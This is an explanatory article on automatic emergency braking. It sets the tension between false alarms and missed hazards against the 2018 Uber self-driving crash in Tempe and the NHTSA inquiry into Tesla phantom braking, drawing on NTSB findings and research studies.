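# False alarms and suppressed emergency braking: the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe and phantom braking

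## Cars that brake by themselves and the two errors they can make

An automatic braking system slows or stops a car without the driver touching the pedal. Sensors scan the road, and a computer applies the brakes if it calculates that something ahead is about to be in the way. The computer can err by braking for a hazard that does not exist or by failing to brake in time for one that does. Changes that make the first error rarer tend to make the second more common.

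Two American cases each show one of these errors. In March 2018, a test car running Uber's experimental self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The software detected her more than five seconds before the impact but did not brake for her. From late 2021, growing numbers of Tesla owners complained that their cars slowed sharply on open highways with nothing in front of them, which they came to call phantom braking.

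### From sensor to brake

Between an object in the road and a car that slows down for it lie five steps: sensing, classifying, predicting, deciding and braking.

Production cars sense the road ahead with a forward-facing camera, a radar or both. The motoring journalist Dan Mihalascu explains in *How Does Automatic Emergency Braking Know When To Stop?* that cameras are good at identifying objects, that radar is good at measuring how far away they are and how fast the gap is closing, and that software combining the two gives a more reliable picture. Uber's test car had eleven cameras, eight radars and a lidar on the roof, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The lidar, which measures distance by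 timing reflected laser pulses, covered every direction to a range of more than 100 metres.

Next, the software labels each detected object. Uber's software had four labels: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist, and "other" for anything it could not identify. The label affected the prediction because the software generated several possible paths for an object from its earlier positions and the typical goal of its class. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for instance, would normally continue along the lane. If a predicted path crossed the test car's own, the software changed the car's speed or course.

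A common measure is time to collision, the distance to the object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car doing 45 mph covers about 20 metres a second, so a stopped truck 60 metres ahead is three seconds away. Real systems also allow for changes of direction, measurement errors, and the chance that the driver will brake or steer first.

The software must then decide whether to brake, early enough for braking to help. By the NTSB's figures, the Uber car could have stopped from 44 mph on the dry road in Tempe in 2.1 seconds of maximum braking. It would have travelled about 21 metres while stopping, a distance it covered in 1.1 seconds at 44 mph. At that speed, full braking prevents a collision with a stationary object only if it starts more than 1.1 seconds before the car would hit it. Braking that starts later only reduces the speed of impact. If the obstacle is a person walking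 across the road, later braking may still prevent a collision by giving the person time to step clear. The car travels another two metres for each tenth of a second the software spends gathering better evidence.

The braking usually comes in stages. According to Mihalascu, the driver may first get a light on the dashboard, a sound, or a slight build-up of pressure in the brakes that readies them for a faster response. The car brakes harder if the driver does nothing and the danger grows. The software keeps recalculating as the car slows and releases the brakes if the obstacle moves away. Many systems also let the driver cancel the braking by steering or pressing the accelerator.

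### False alarms, missed hazards and the threshold

A **false alarm**, or false positive, occurs when the system reports or reacts to a hazard that does not exist. For example, the software might mistake the shadow of an overpass for an obstacle, making the car brake hard on a clear highway with traffic close behind.

A **missed hazard**, or false negative, is a real hazard that the system reacts to too late or not at all. Suppose a pedestrian is crossing a wide road at night, far from any crosswalk. The software detects something but labels it a vehicle staying in the next lane, so the car continues at full speed. Even if the software corrects the label half a second before impact, the hazard counts as missed because the car no longer has room to stop.

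The **threshold** is the strength of evidence at which the system acts. Suppose the software gives every object ahead a danger score from 0 to 100, and the shadow scores 40 and the pedestrian 55. With the threshold at 30 the car brakes for both, at 70 it brakes for neither, and at 50 it brakes only for the pedestrian. But other shadows will score 60, and some pedestrians, in dark clothes or half hidden, will score 45, so no threshold is right for all of them. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed hazards, and lowering it does the reverse. To reduce both errors at once, engineers have to make the scores of shadows and pedestrians overlap less, which takes better sensors, better software or more time to observe each object.

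Real systems have more than one threshold. They require less evidence to sound a chime than to brake to a full stop, because a needless chime does less harm, and manufacturers also adjust the timing to the car's speed and the type of hazard. A threshold can also be a delay. If the software must keep detecting a danger for a full second before the car brakes, the car won't brake for a danger that appears for only half a second, however clear it was. Uber's system had this kind of delay.

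### Who watches the road

Several kinds of system can warn of a hazard or brake for one, and they leave the human with very different jobs.

| System | What it does | Who watches the road |
|---|---|---|
| Forward collision warning (FCW) | Warns of an imminent collision ahead; does not brake | The driver |
| Automatic emergency braking (AEB) | Brakes when a collision is imminent | The driver |
| Driver assistance, such as adaptive cruise control or Tesla's Autopilot | Controls speed, steering or both for long stretches | The driver |
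| Automated driving system (ADS) | Does the whole driving task on its route | The system; in a prototype under test, a human operator as well |

Forward collision warning (FCW) and automatic emergency braking (AEB) operate only in an emergency. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for vehicles in the United States. Its 2024 rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, defines AEB as a system that applies the brakes if the driver has not done so and adds force if the driver has braked too gently. Some versions detect pedestrians as well as vehicles.

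Driver assistance, by contrast, works continuously. Adaptive cruise control brakes and accelerates to keep a set distance from the vehicle in front, and other functions add steering. NHTSA's *Driver Assistance Technologies* gives the same rule for everything from a collision warning to combined steering and speed control: "You Drive, You Monitor." But the NTSB has warned that brand names such as Autopilot, ProPilot and Pilot Assist can add to public confusion about how much these systems do.

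An ADS watches the road in place of the driver, within the area and conditions it was designed for. The industry rates driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5, and an ADS is a system at Level 3 or above. At Level 3, a human must still be ready to take control when the system signals, which is no longer required at Levels 4 and 5. According to NHTSA, consumers cannot yet buy a car at Level 3, 4 or 5.

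Uber's system does not fit neatly into this scheme. The NTSB put its intended level at 4, and on its mapped routes it did all the driving, including changing lanes, overtaking slower vehicles and stopping at traffic lights. But it was a prototype, so Uber placed an employee, the vehicle operator, in the driver's seat. The operator was instructed to monitor the road, keep hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and take over in an emergency. This was much the same duty as that of a driver using Autopilot, although for long stretches the operator had nothing else to do.

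### A death in Tempe and complaints about Teslas

On Sunday 18 March 2018, at 9:58 p.m., Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across the northbound lanes of North Mill Avenue in Tempe, at a spot with no crosswalk. The road was dry and lit. A 2017 Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its automated driving system (ADS) was approaching at the speed limit of 45 mph. It was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route and had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. The ADS first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, and when it did detect an emergency, its design suppressed hard braking. The operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone, looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and she died at the scene.

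The Tesla case began with complaints about unexpected braking in Model 3 and Model Y cars of the 2021 and 2022 model years, which NHTSA started receiving in November 2021. NHTSA had 314 complaints by 16 February 2022, when it opened an investigation covering 695,000 vehicles. *ODI Resume* (2026), the summary with which NHTSA's defects office closed the case, describes the typical complaint. With cruise control, Autopilot or Full Self-Driving switched on, the car lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, and the driver saw no vehicle ahead that could explain it. Many drivers mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. Most pressed the accelerator to override the braking. NHTSA identified no collisions and closed the investigation on 29 June 2026, citing a "low demonstrated hazard to drivers", but said that this was not a finding that no safety defect exists.

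In both cases, a system had to determine whether the signs of a hazard were strong enough to justify slowing down, and the two systems erred in opposite directions. The parallel is not exact. The Tesla complaints concern driver assistance, and NHTSA treats the problem as separate from AEB, which stays active in those cars whether or not cruise control is on and gives a visible and audible warning when it intervenes. In Tempe, the suppression of braking was only part of the problem, since the software had also failed to classify Herzberg correctly or predict her path. The Tempe evidence includes a log, accurate to a tenth of a second, of what one system computed before one crash, while much of the Tesla record consists of drivers' reports that they saw no hazard.

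### What the NTSB and NHTSA can do

The two agencies have similar initials but different powers. Congress created the NTSB in 1967 and made it fully independent of the Department of Transportation in 1974. The NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board* explains that Congress wanted the investigator to be separate from the department because an accident may expose failings in the system the department regulates. The NTSB investigates every civil aviation accident in the country but only selected highway crashes. It establishes the facts, determines a probable cause and recommends changes.

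The NTSB cannot compel anyone to carry out its recommendations, and it acknowledges in *Fiscal Year 2026 Budget Request* (2025) that it has no authority to regulate vehicles or start enforcement action. Department of Transportation agencies, including NHTSA, must answer each recommendation within 90 days, but they may refuse if they give reasons, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)*. Still, by the NTSB's own count, recipients have carried out 82 percent of the recommendations it has closed. After the Tempe crash it issued six recommendations, two to NHTSA, two to the state of Arizona, one to the association of state motor vehicle administrators and one to Uber.

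The NTSB investigates crashes to prevent future ones and does not assign fault or blame. It found that the probable cause of the Tempe crash was the operator's failure to watch the road and the automated driving system. It listed Uber's weak safety procedures, Arizona's insufficient oversight, and Herzberg's crossing the road while impaired by drugs as contributing factors. These findings do not settle who is liable, and federal law bars the use of NTSB reports in civil suits for damages. The police and the FBI handle criminal investigations.

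NHTSA, part of the Department of Transportation, does have enforcement powers. It writes the federal safety standards that new vehicles must meet, although at the time of the Tempe crash it had written none for FCW, AEB or automated driving systems. It also investigates suspected defects and can order a recall, which requires the manufacturer to fix the fault for free. A manufacturer can challenge the order in federal court, where the agency must prove that the defect exists and that it is related to safety, according to NHTSA's *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects and Recalls*. States set the rules for operating vehicles on public roads.

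The Tesla inquiry was a preliminary evaluation, which NHTSA aims to finish within eight months, according to its *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*, but it took four years and four months. NHTSA has no jurisdiction over defects unrelated to safety, and a defect counts as safety-related only if it poses an unreasonable risk. Complaints that a car brakes for no reason, however many there are, are therefore not by themselves grounds for the agency to order a recall.

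## Why false alarms are common and what they cost

The right threshold for braking depends on how the harm of braking for nothing compares with the harm of failing to brake for a real hazard, and on how rare real hazards are. On ordinary roads, they are so rare that even an accurate detector can produce far more false alarms than true ones.

### How sure the car should be before it brakes

Suppose the software puts the probability that an object ahead is a real hazard at p. If the car brakes, the braking is needless with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. If the car carries on, it fails to brake for a real hazard with probability p, at an expected cost of p × C_miss. Braking is the better choice when carrying on would cost more, which works out as:

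Brake when p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

C_false is the average harm from braking needlessly, including the jolt, the driver's loss of trust and the risk of being hit from behind. C_miss is the average harm from not braking for a real hazard, which may be a death. Both can be measured in any unit they share, because only their ratio affects the answer.

Motro, Ghosh and Bhat (2017) derive this rule for collision alarms in general in *Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection*. In their example, a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, which puts the threshold at 1/11, or about 9 percent. A car following the rule would brake for an object that was probably harmless, and at exactly that threshold ten out of eleven brakings would be needless. If a miss is a thousand times as bad, the threshold drops to about 0.1 percent.

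Errors in p also do more harm when a miss is very harmful. Suppose a miss does 1,000 units of harm, a false alarm does 1, and the true probability of a hazard is 1 percent. The expected harm is about 1 unit from braking and 10 from carrying on. Software that rounds the 1 percent down to zero will carry on, so an error of one percentage point makes the expected harm about ten times as large.

The formula assumes that braking for a real hazard does no harm and prevents all the harm the hazard would cause. When the car is already too close to stop, braking prevents only part of that harm, and C_miss should count only that part. C_miss and C_false also change from moment to moment. Brad Templeton, in a 2018 post on the blog 4brad, *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down*, suggested that a self-driving car could require more certainty before braking hard when another car is close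 behind, and brake for "ghosts" when the road behind is empty. A car close behind raises C_false, which raises the threshold.

### Rare hazards make most alarms false

The following numbers are illustrative. A car's software has to judge a stream of candidate objects, such as parked cars, road signs, shadows and people waiting at the kerb. Suppose that 1 in 100,000 of them is a real hazard, and that the detector catches 99 percent of hazards and wrongly fires on 0.1 percent of harmless objects. Over ten million objects, the results would be:

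| | Real hazards | Harmless objects |
|---|---|---|
| Car brakes | 99 | about 10,000 |
| Car does not brake | 1 | about 9,989,900 |
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 |

The car brakes about 10,100 times, and only 99 of those brakings, about 1 percent, are justified. The detector fires on only one harmless object in a thousand, but there are 99,999 harmless objects for every hazard. For half of the brakings to be justified, the false alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to 0.001 percent, with no increase in missed hazards.

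Under the decision rule, braking on a 1 percent chance makes sense only if a miss is at least a hundred times as bad as a false alarm. That is plausible when the possible hazard is a pedestrian and the road behind is clear. But few drivers would tolerate a car that braked unnecessarily a hundred times for every time it needed to brake.

Before collision-warning systems were common, Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) argued in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that only a small proportion of alarms will precede a real collision, because collisions are so rare. This is true, they wrote, even with a sensitive detector and a low false alarm rate. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) had already made the same point about automated warnings in general, adding that it holds even at very strict thresholds.

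Some needless alarms involve no sensor error. In *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, a master's thesis on forward collision warning, Jones points out that a threat can disappear after the alert. A car ahead that slows to turn off the road would be a hazard if it stayed in the lane, but it may be gone a second later. Earlier warnings give the driver more time to react, but they also make these needless alarms more frequent.

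AEB in production cars fires needlessly much less often than the imaginary detector above. In 2017, Consumer Reports' *positive impact of advanced safety systems for cars* gave results from a survey of more than 57,000 subscribers, who owned nearly 66,000 vehicles from model years 2011 to 2017. About 45 percent of the vehicles with FCW had given at least one false alert, while about 18 percent of those with AEB had braked without good reason. Owners may misjudge what their cars reacted to, and these are old models. Still, the gap fits the lower threshold that manufacturers set for warnings. The remaining errors affect a very large fleet: according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), nearly all new US vehicles up to 10,000 pounds now have AEB. (IIHS, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, is a research body funded by insurers.)

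### Raising the threshold or waiting for more evidence

Engineers who cannot improve the detector itself can make it fire less often either by raising the threshold or by requiring the evidence to persist for some time before the car brakes.

*Vision Zero* (2019) describes AEB as having a high threshold. Sudden hard braking frightens people and risks a rear-end crash, so manufacturers set AEB to produce extremely few false alarms and accept more missed hazards. The paper proposes braking earlier and limiting jerk, the rate at which braking builds up. A false alarm then jolts the driver less and gives the car behind more time to respond. This lowers C_false and so justifies a lower threshold, which reduces misses.

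Suppose that raising the imaginary detector's threshold cuts its rate of false firing from 0.1 to 0.001 percent, but also lowers the share of hazards it catches from 99 to 80 percent. Over the same ten million objects, needless brakings fall from about 10,000 to about 100, and missed hazards rise from 1 to 20. That is about 9,900 fewer false alarms and 19 more misses, so the change is worth making only if a miss does less harm than about 520 false alarms.

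Narrowing the area where a system looks for hazards can have the same effect as raising its threshold. In *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking*, Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano (2026) added an emergency brake to a simulated self-driving car. To suppress false braking, they narrowed the zone in which an obstacle counted to 1.3 metres on either side of the car's planned path. In one run through 150 traffic scenes, the car still caused collisions in 12. Six of those involved obstacles about two metres to the side, which entered the zone too late or never entered it.

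The other method, persistence, increases the distance a car needs to stop. During a one-second delay like Uber's, a car going 43 mph covers about 19 metres. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead of a car at that speed. With the braking performance the NTSB calculated for the Uber car, braking fully at once would stop the car in about 20 metres, 10 metres short of the pedestrian. If the car waits a second first, it has only 11 metres left to brake and is still travelling at about 29 mph when it reaches the pedestrian.

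Waiting can also prevent a reaction altogether, because the software may briefly fail to detect a real hazard. Hiratsuka and colleagues' brake needs at least six consecutive readings, taken ten times a second, to estimate how fast the gap is closing, and a single missed detection restarts the count. If the software detects a pedestrian in 95 percent of readings, independently each time, it will detect the pedestrian in six consecutive readings only about 74 percent of the time. Even with no missed detections, half a second passes between the first reading and the sixth, in which a car at 43 mph travels almost 10 metres.

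*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) measures the trade-off between needless and missed braking in a last-resort brake that requires danger to show up in several consecutive sensor scans. The system braked needlessly in 799 of 71,497 trials (1.12 percent) where something crossed the car's path harmlessly. In another 34,663 crossing trials, braking in time could have prevented a collision, but the system gave no brake command in 24.2 percent of them. When the danger was a braking vehicle ahead, it missed only 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions. The paper defends the high miss rate for crossings by arguing that the car's main driving software should deal with anything visible for several scans, but this assumes that the main software is working when the backup is needed.

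Waiting for a detection to persist works best when errors are independent from one reading to the next. If a detector wrongly fires on 0.1 percent of readings at random, the chance of two false readings in a row is one in a million, and six in a row will practically never happen. But suppose that a tenth of the false readings come from something that looks like an obstacle for as long as the car approaches it. Then the false alarm rate cannot fall below 0.01 percent, however long the car waits. After the first few readings, waiting longer uses up braking distance and removes almost no false alarms.

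Many drivers mentioned shadows on the road in the complaints about Teslas that NHTSA reviewed. Shadows could cause lasting errors, because a camera that mistakes a shadow for an object in one frame is likely to do so in the next, when the light and the shape have hardly changed. Checking with a different kind of sensor is more useful in such cases than checking again with the same camera. Radar, for instance, does not depend on sunlight, although it makes errors of its own.

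### Collisions from behind

The most direct physical danger of false braking is that the vehicle behind cannot stop in time. NHTSA has investigated this in two fleets of robotaxis. Its *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024) reports 7,632 hard-braking events in vehicles run by Cruise and finds that the vehicles contributed to 10 crashes, or about one for every 760 events. Four of the crashes injured someone outside a car, such as a cyclist or motorcyclist. The crash rate is a poor estimate of the danger of false alarms because NHTSA counted every hard braking, whether or not it was appropriate.

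The other fleet belonged to Zoox and had only 258 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), hard braking by Zoox's software contributed to four collisions, three of which caused injuries. All four involved vulnerable road users. Zoox acknowledged in its recall that the software might have "incorrectly anticipated a collision and braked unnecessarily hard". Both companies updated their software, and NHTSA closed the cases after seeing data showing that hard braking had become less of a problem.

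Privately owned cars have the problem too. When NHTSA stepped up an inquiry into unintended AEB activation in Hondas in April 2024, it had reports of 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that might be related. These were allegations, and the agency had not yet established the cause. The Tesla inquiry identified no collisions despite thousands of complaints. The risk from a needless slowdown therefore varies widely with how hard the car brakes, how soon the driver overrides it and how closely other vehicles follow.

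In the first set of simulation runs by Hiratsuka and colleagues, adding an emergency brake cut the number of scenes in which the car caused a collision from 35 to 12, out of 150. However, the number in which another vehicle ran into the back of the car rose from 15 to 25. The official score left out this increase because the simulator did not count being hit from behind as the car's fault. The brake may also prevent fewer collisions on new roads, because the researchers had tuned it on the same 150 scenes.

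### People who stop heeding the system or switch it off

A false alarm that causes no collision can still change how people respond to the next alarm. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, measured this with 32 students, who used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge. They had to press a key whenever the gauge left its safe range, which happened in half of each student's 80 30-second trials.

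One group had no alarm, and a second had an alarm that was always right. The other two groups had alarms that were each right in 60 percent of trials. One was prone to false alarms: it sounded for all 40 failures, but also in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The other was prone to misses and sounded for only 8 of the 40 failures, though it never sounded falsely.

| Group | Average response time, all failures | Average response time after a true alarm |
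|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 0.82 s | – |
| Perfect alarm | 0.42 s | 0.41 s |
| False-alarm-prone alarm | 1.91 s | 1.69 s |
| Miss-prone alarm | 0.88 s | 0.37 s |

Students with the false-alarm-prone alarm took more than four times as long to respond to a true alarm as those with the miss-prone one. They were also slower than students with no alarm, and worse at telling failures from normal readings. They still agreed with 93 percent of true alarms, and Dixon and colleagues conclude that they spent the extra time checking the gauge first.

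False alarms also hurt performance while the alarm was silent. Psychologists call acting on an alarm "compliance" and trusting its silence "reliance". Students with the false-alarm-prone system had no reason to watch the gauge when the alarm was silent, since it never missed a failure. Yet they did worse at the joystick task during the silence than students with the perfect alarm, apparently because they kept checking the gauge. Misses reduced reliance but had no measurable effect on compliance. One explanation the researchers offer is that people notice a false alarm immediately but may not notice a miss, so false alarms do more to convince them that the whole system is unreliable. In at least one other experiment, misses also reduced compliance, though less than false alarms did.

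The groups had only eight people each, and watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge is unlike driving. A driver can often check a collision warning with one glance through the windscreen. On the other hand, 40 of the 72 alarms that the false-alarm-prone group heard were true, or 56 percent, compared with about 1 percent in the base-rate example. If drivers hesitated as long as these students did, the 1.3 seconds between the two imperfect alarms would amount to 25 metres at 43 mph. (Automation that seldom errs brings the separate problem of inattention.)

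AEB brakes without waiting for the driver to respond, so drivers who mistrust it may override it or turn it off. A driver who has learned that the car brakes for nothing may press the accelerator as soon as it slows. That is the right response to phantom braking, but the driver may do the same when the car brakes for a cyclist they have not seen.

Estimates of how many drivers switch off emergency braking differ widely. The British consumer group Which? surveyed 1,561 car owners in January 2025 and reported that 34 percent switched it off at least some of the time. Suncorp's *New AAMI Crash Index research* (2025), a survey of 2,007 Australian drivers for an insurance brand, found that one in five had disabled some safety feature. Of that fifth, 69 percent called the features annoying, distracting or too sensitive, but only 16 percent had turned down or disabled automatic emergency braking,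 and 11 percent had done so with forward collision warning. Those groups make up about 3 percent and 2 percent of all the drivers surveyed.

Direct observation also suggests that few drivers leave AEB off. *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention* (Cox, Reagan and Cicchino, 2024) reports what trained observers found when they checked the settings of cars brought in for servicing at dealerships around Washington, DC. AEB was on in 93 percent of the 293 cars that let the driver change the front crash prevention setting and saved the change. Among Ford F-150 pickups, 14 percent had the whole system off, an option Ford provides because owners may mount equipment such as a plough on the front bumper.

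These figures are partly compatible, because Which? asked about switching AEB off some of the time, while the IIHS observers recorded its setting on one day. The systems also differ between countries, and people may misremember which feature they disabled. Cox and colleagues report that most manufacturers have either removed the off switch or made AEB turn itself back on whenever the car starts, so an annoyed driver can disable it for one trip at most. This is another reason the IIHS sample was small.

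Studies cited by Cox and colleagues found that FCW combined with AEB reduces the risk of running into the vehicle ahead by up to half. Drivers who switch the system off because of false alarms lose that protection, and a design that turns AEB back on for each trip restores it. But a driver troubled by false braking then has to put up with it, disable AEB again on every trip or get the manufacturer to fix it.

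## How Uber's software lost track of the pedestrian

Uber's automated driving system (ADS) detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but did not calculate that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before. For most of the time in between, it predicted that she would stay out of the car's way. The software did not brake during that time because it had found no collision to avoid, not because a threshold or delay meant to prevent false alarms was holding back the brakes.

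### From sensor data to a predicted path

The ADS combined data from its lidar, radar and cameras into one set of tracked objects, each with a position, heading, speed and class. According to the NTSB, a priority scheme favoured some sensors over others and recent observations over older ones. In the Tempe log, the first classification came from the radar and the rest from the lidar. None came from the cameras, and Herzberg becomes visible in the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before the impact.

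Path prediction relied on an object's earlier positions and the typical goal of its class. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the investigators' technical account of the system, sets out the rules:

- A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane normally had the goal of travelling along that lane.
- An object classed as "other" had no goal. The software treated its current position as fixed and did not consider it a possible obstacle unless that position lay directly in the car's path.
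- A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no explicit goal. The software could still predict a path from the person's observed velocity, provided that it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian.

When the software changed an object's class, it stopped using the object's tracking history, which recorded its earlier positions. A vehicle relabelled as a bicycle therefore entered the prediction step with only one known position. The NTSB does not give Uber's reason for this design. One possible reason is that a new label can mean the system has mixed up two neighbouring objects, so the old positions may belong to something else.

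### The log from 5.6 to 1.2 seconds before impact

The table shows how the software classified Herzberg and where it predicted she would go. The distances are approximate. The NTSB gives those at 5.6 and 3.9 seconds before impact, and the others are calculated from the logged speeds.

| Seconds before impact | Car's distance from impact point | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 107 m | Vehicle (radar) | None |
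| 5.2 | 100 m | Other (lidar, as in all later rows) | Static |
| 4.2 | 80 m | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | 74 m | Vehicle | Along the left through lane, next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 to 52 m | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 50 m | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | 48 m | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 28 m | Other | Static, partly in the car's path |
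| 1.2 | 22 m | Bicycle | Along the car's lane, fully in its path |

Herzberg was walking across the road all this time. She had just entered the left through lane 3.9 seconds before impact and was partly in the car's lane at 1.5 seconds. The left lane is 4.1 metres wide, so she was crossing at about 1.7 metres a second, a brisk walk.

Software needs at least two positions to calculate how fast something is moving. Each time Uber's software changed the pedestrian's class, it had only one position to use, so it predicted that she would stay where she was. If the class then held for a moment, the software predicted her path from a short history of positions and the goal it assigned to both vehicles and bicycles, which was to follow the lane. She moved only about 17 centimetres sideways in a tenth of a second, which was little evidence against that goal. The software therefore switched between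 wrongly predicting that she would stay still and wrongly predicting that she would travel along the next lane, and neither prediction put her in the car's path.

The resets do not fully explain the wrong predictions. From 5.2 to 4.2 seconds before impact, the software consistently classified her as "other" and treated her as stationary, as it did every object in that class. From 2.5 to 1.5 seconds, it consistently classified her as "bicycle". By the end of that second, it had tracked her moving about 1.7 metres sideways without a reset, but it still predicted that she would follow the left lane. The NTSB notes that path prediction depended on many factors its table leaves out, but this evidence suggests that the software gave more weight to the goal it had assigned her than to her actual movement.

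At 1.5 seconds before impact, with Herzberg partly in the car's lane, the software planned to steer to the right of her. It had just reclassified her as "other" and so treated her as stationary. But she was walking from left to right, so the plan could work only if she stopped. By 1.2 seconds, the car could no longer steer around her, and the software had classified her as a bicycle again. It predicted that she would travel along the lane she was in, which was now the car's lane, rather than continue across the road.

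The car did slow from 44.8 to 43.2 mph during these seconds, but only because it was approaching a planned right turn.

Other driving software also changes how it classifies the objects it tracks. In *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty*, Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues (2021) examined driving data released by Lyft and found that the most likely class changed for 2.1 percent of tracked objects. The most common changes were between "unknown" and a known class, much like those in Tempe. In one case the software classified a pedestrian who was waiting to cross as a car. Taking a majority vote over half a second corrected only 1 to 3 percent of the cases, so most of the changes were not momentary.

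Their own method gives the prediction software the probability of every class, whereas most prediction software uses only the most likely one. In principle, if an object is probably a bicycle but possibly a pedestrian, the software can still allow for it moving like a pedestrian. This helps less when the classifier is overconfident. In the Lyft data, the classifier gave the most likely class an average probability of more than 90 percent, even though some of those labels later changed.

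Prediction software still tends to depend on an unbroken track. In *HiMAP*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) note that trackers often lose objects or confuse one with another, especially in crowded scenes, which makes predictions worse. Their software reconstructs an object's history from maps of everything the car detected in earlier moments, without knowing which detection belonged to which object. In tests without tracking, its error in predicting objects' final positions was 11 percent lower than that of a strong existing model adapted to the same conditions. Uber's software had an easier problem because it tracked Herzberg until the crash, but it did not use the earlier positions it had recorded for her.

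### Pedestrians away from a crosswalk

Many accounts give a simpler explanation, that the software could not recognise a jaywalker. When the NTSB released its evidence, *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian...* (Beene and Levin, 2019) reported that the car "wasn't programmed to recognize and react to jaywalkers". IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude Toward Safety* went further, stating that the system could not classify anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) still quotes an account in which the car "had not been programmed to classify a jaywalker".

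According to the analysis in the NTSB's final report, the system could detect and identify pedestrians but would not assign them the goal of jaywalking. The rule about observed velocity supports this, since it would be pointless if the software could not classify people as pedestrians away from a crosswalk. Some of the NTSB's wording could suggest otherwise, because both of its reports link the failure to classify Herzberg as a pedestrian to the lack of a crosswalk.

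The wrong class and the missing goal were separate failures. If the software had consistently classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, it might have predicted her crossing from her velocity, even without the goal. Adding the goal alone would not have helped, because the software would have given it only to objects it classified as pedestrians. The NTSB does not explain why the lidar data never produced the right class, beyond saying that identifying objects is difficult for any automated driving system. Herzberg may have been harder to classify because she was pushing a bicycle, though she was between it and the car.

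The NTSB also does not say why Uber left out the goal. Including it would cause more false alarms, because most people standing at a kerb are not about to step out, and a car that treats each of them as a possible jaywalker may slow down for many of them unnecessarily. But false alarms are a weak reason to ignore the possibility of jaywalking when a person is already in the road, as Herzberg was when the radar first detected her.

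Uber had good reason to expect jaywalkers. Its fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they encountered jaywalkers while the cars were driving themselves. The NTSB used "routinely" in one part of its report and "occasionally" in another to describe how often this happened. Uber also trained operators for such encounters on a closed course, with motorised dummies as pedestrians.

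The crash site also had some foot traffic. In June 2018, the city counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists in one day along about 500 feet of the road, where there is no sidewalk. A musical event nearby probably raised the numbers. Brick paving on the median looked like a path, but signs directed people to the crosswalk 380 feet north of the crash site.

In the 18 months before the crash, Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents involving its cars in autonomous mode, none of which involved a car hitting a pedestrian. This doesn't show that the software could handle jaywalkers, because operators could take over when it failed to react, and many people cross when the nearest car is still far away.

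### Detected early, recognised late

Uber's software recognised an object as a hazard when it calculated that the object would be in the car's way. In Tempe, it did this 4.4 seconds after it first detected the pedestrian, and the car covered about 85 metres in that time.

The software could have avoided the emergency by recognising the hazard earlier. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres from the impact point, and the software had been detecting Herzberg for 1.7 seconds. If it had kept her earlier positions, it could have estimated her walking pace. At 1.7 metres a second, she would walk 6.6 metres before the car reached her, taking her across the left lane and 2.5 metres into the car's lane, directly in front of it. Stopping within 74 metres would have required braking at a little under 3 metres per second squared, less than half the threshold of 7 above which Uber's software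 classed a situation as an emergency.

The car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian 1.2 seconds before impact, and it needed 21 metres to stop under full braking. The emergency logic then withheld braking for one second. Even a perfect emergency brake would have had almost no margin, because it would have been alerted to the hazard just as late.

Better sensors might not have helped. The radar detected Herzberg from 107 metres, and the lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, at about 100 metres. A longer-range sensor would have given the software more time, but the software might just have kept switching between the same wrong predictions.

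### Was she dismissed as a false positive?

The popular claim that the software dismissed Herzberg as a "false positive" goes back to a May 2018 story by the news site The Information, published well before the NTSB released the log. According to the summary in Meyer (2018), *Uber Reportedly Knows Why Its Self-Driving Tech Didn't Prevent...*, the system had detected her but decided that "it didn't need to react right away", because it dismissed objects in its path too readily. Uber declined to comment on the specifics.

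The log contradicts this account for the period up to 1.2 seconds before the impact. Until then, Uber's software had not calculated that a collision was imminent, so it had no hazard to dismiss as a false alarm. Two of the three classes it gave Herzberg, vehicle and bicycle, were things it was designed to avoid. And when it detected her partly in the car's lane, it planned to steer around her, which it would have had no reason to do if it were treating her as harmless.

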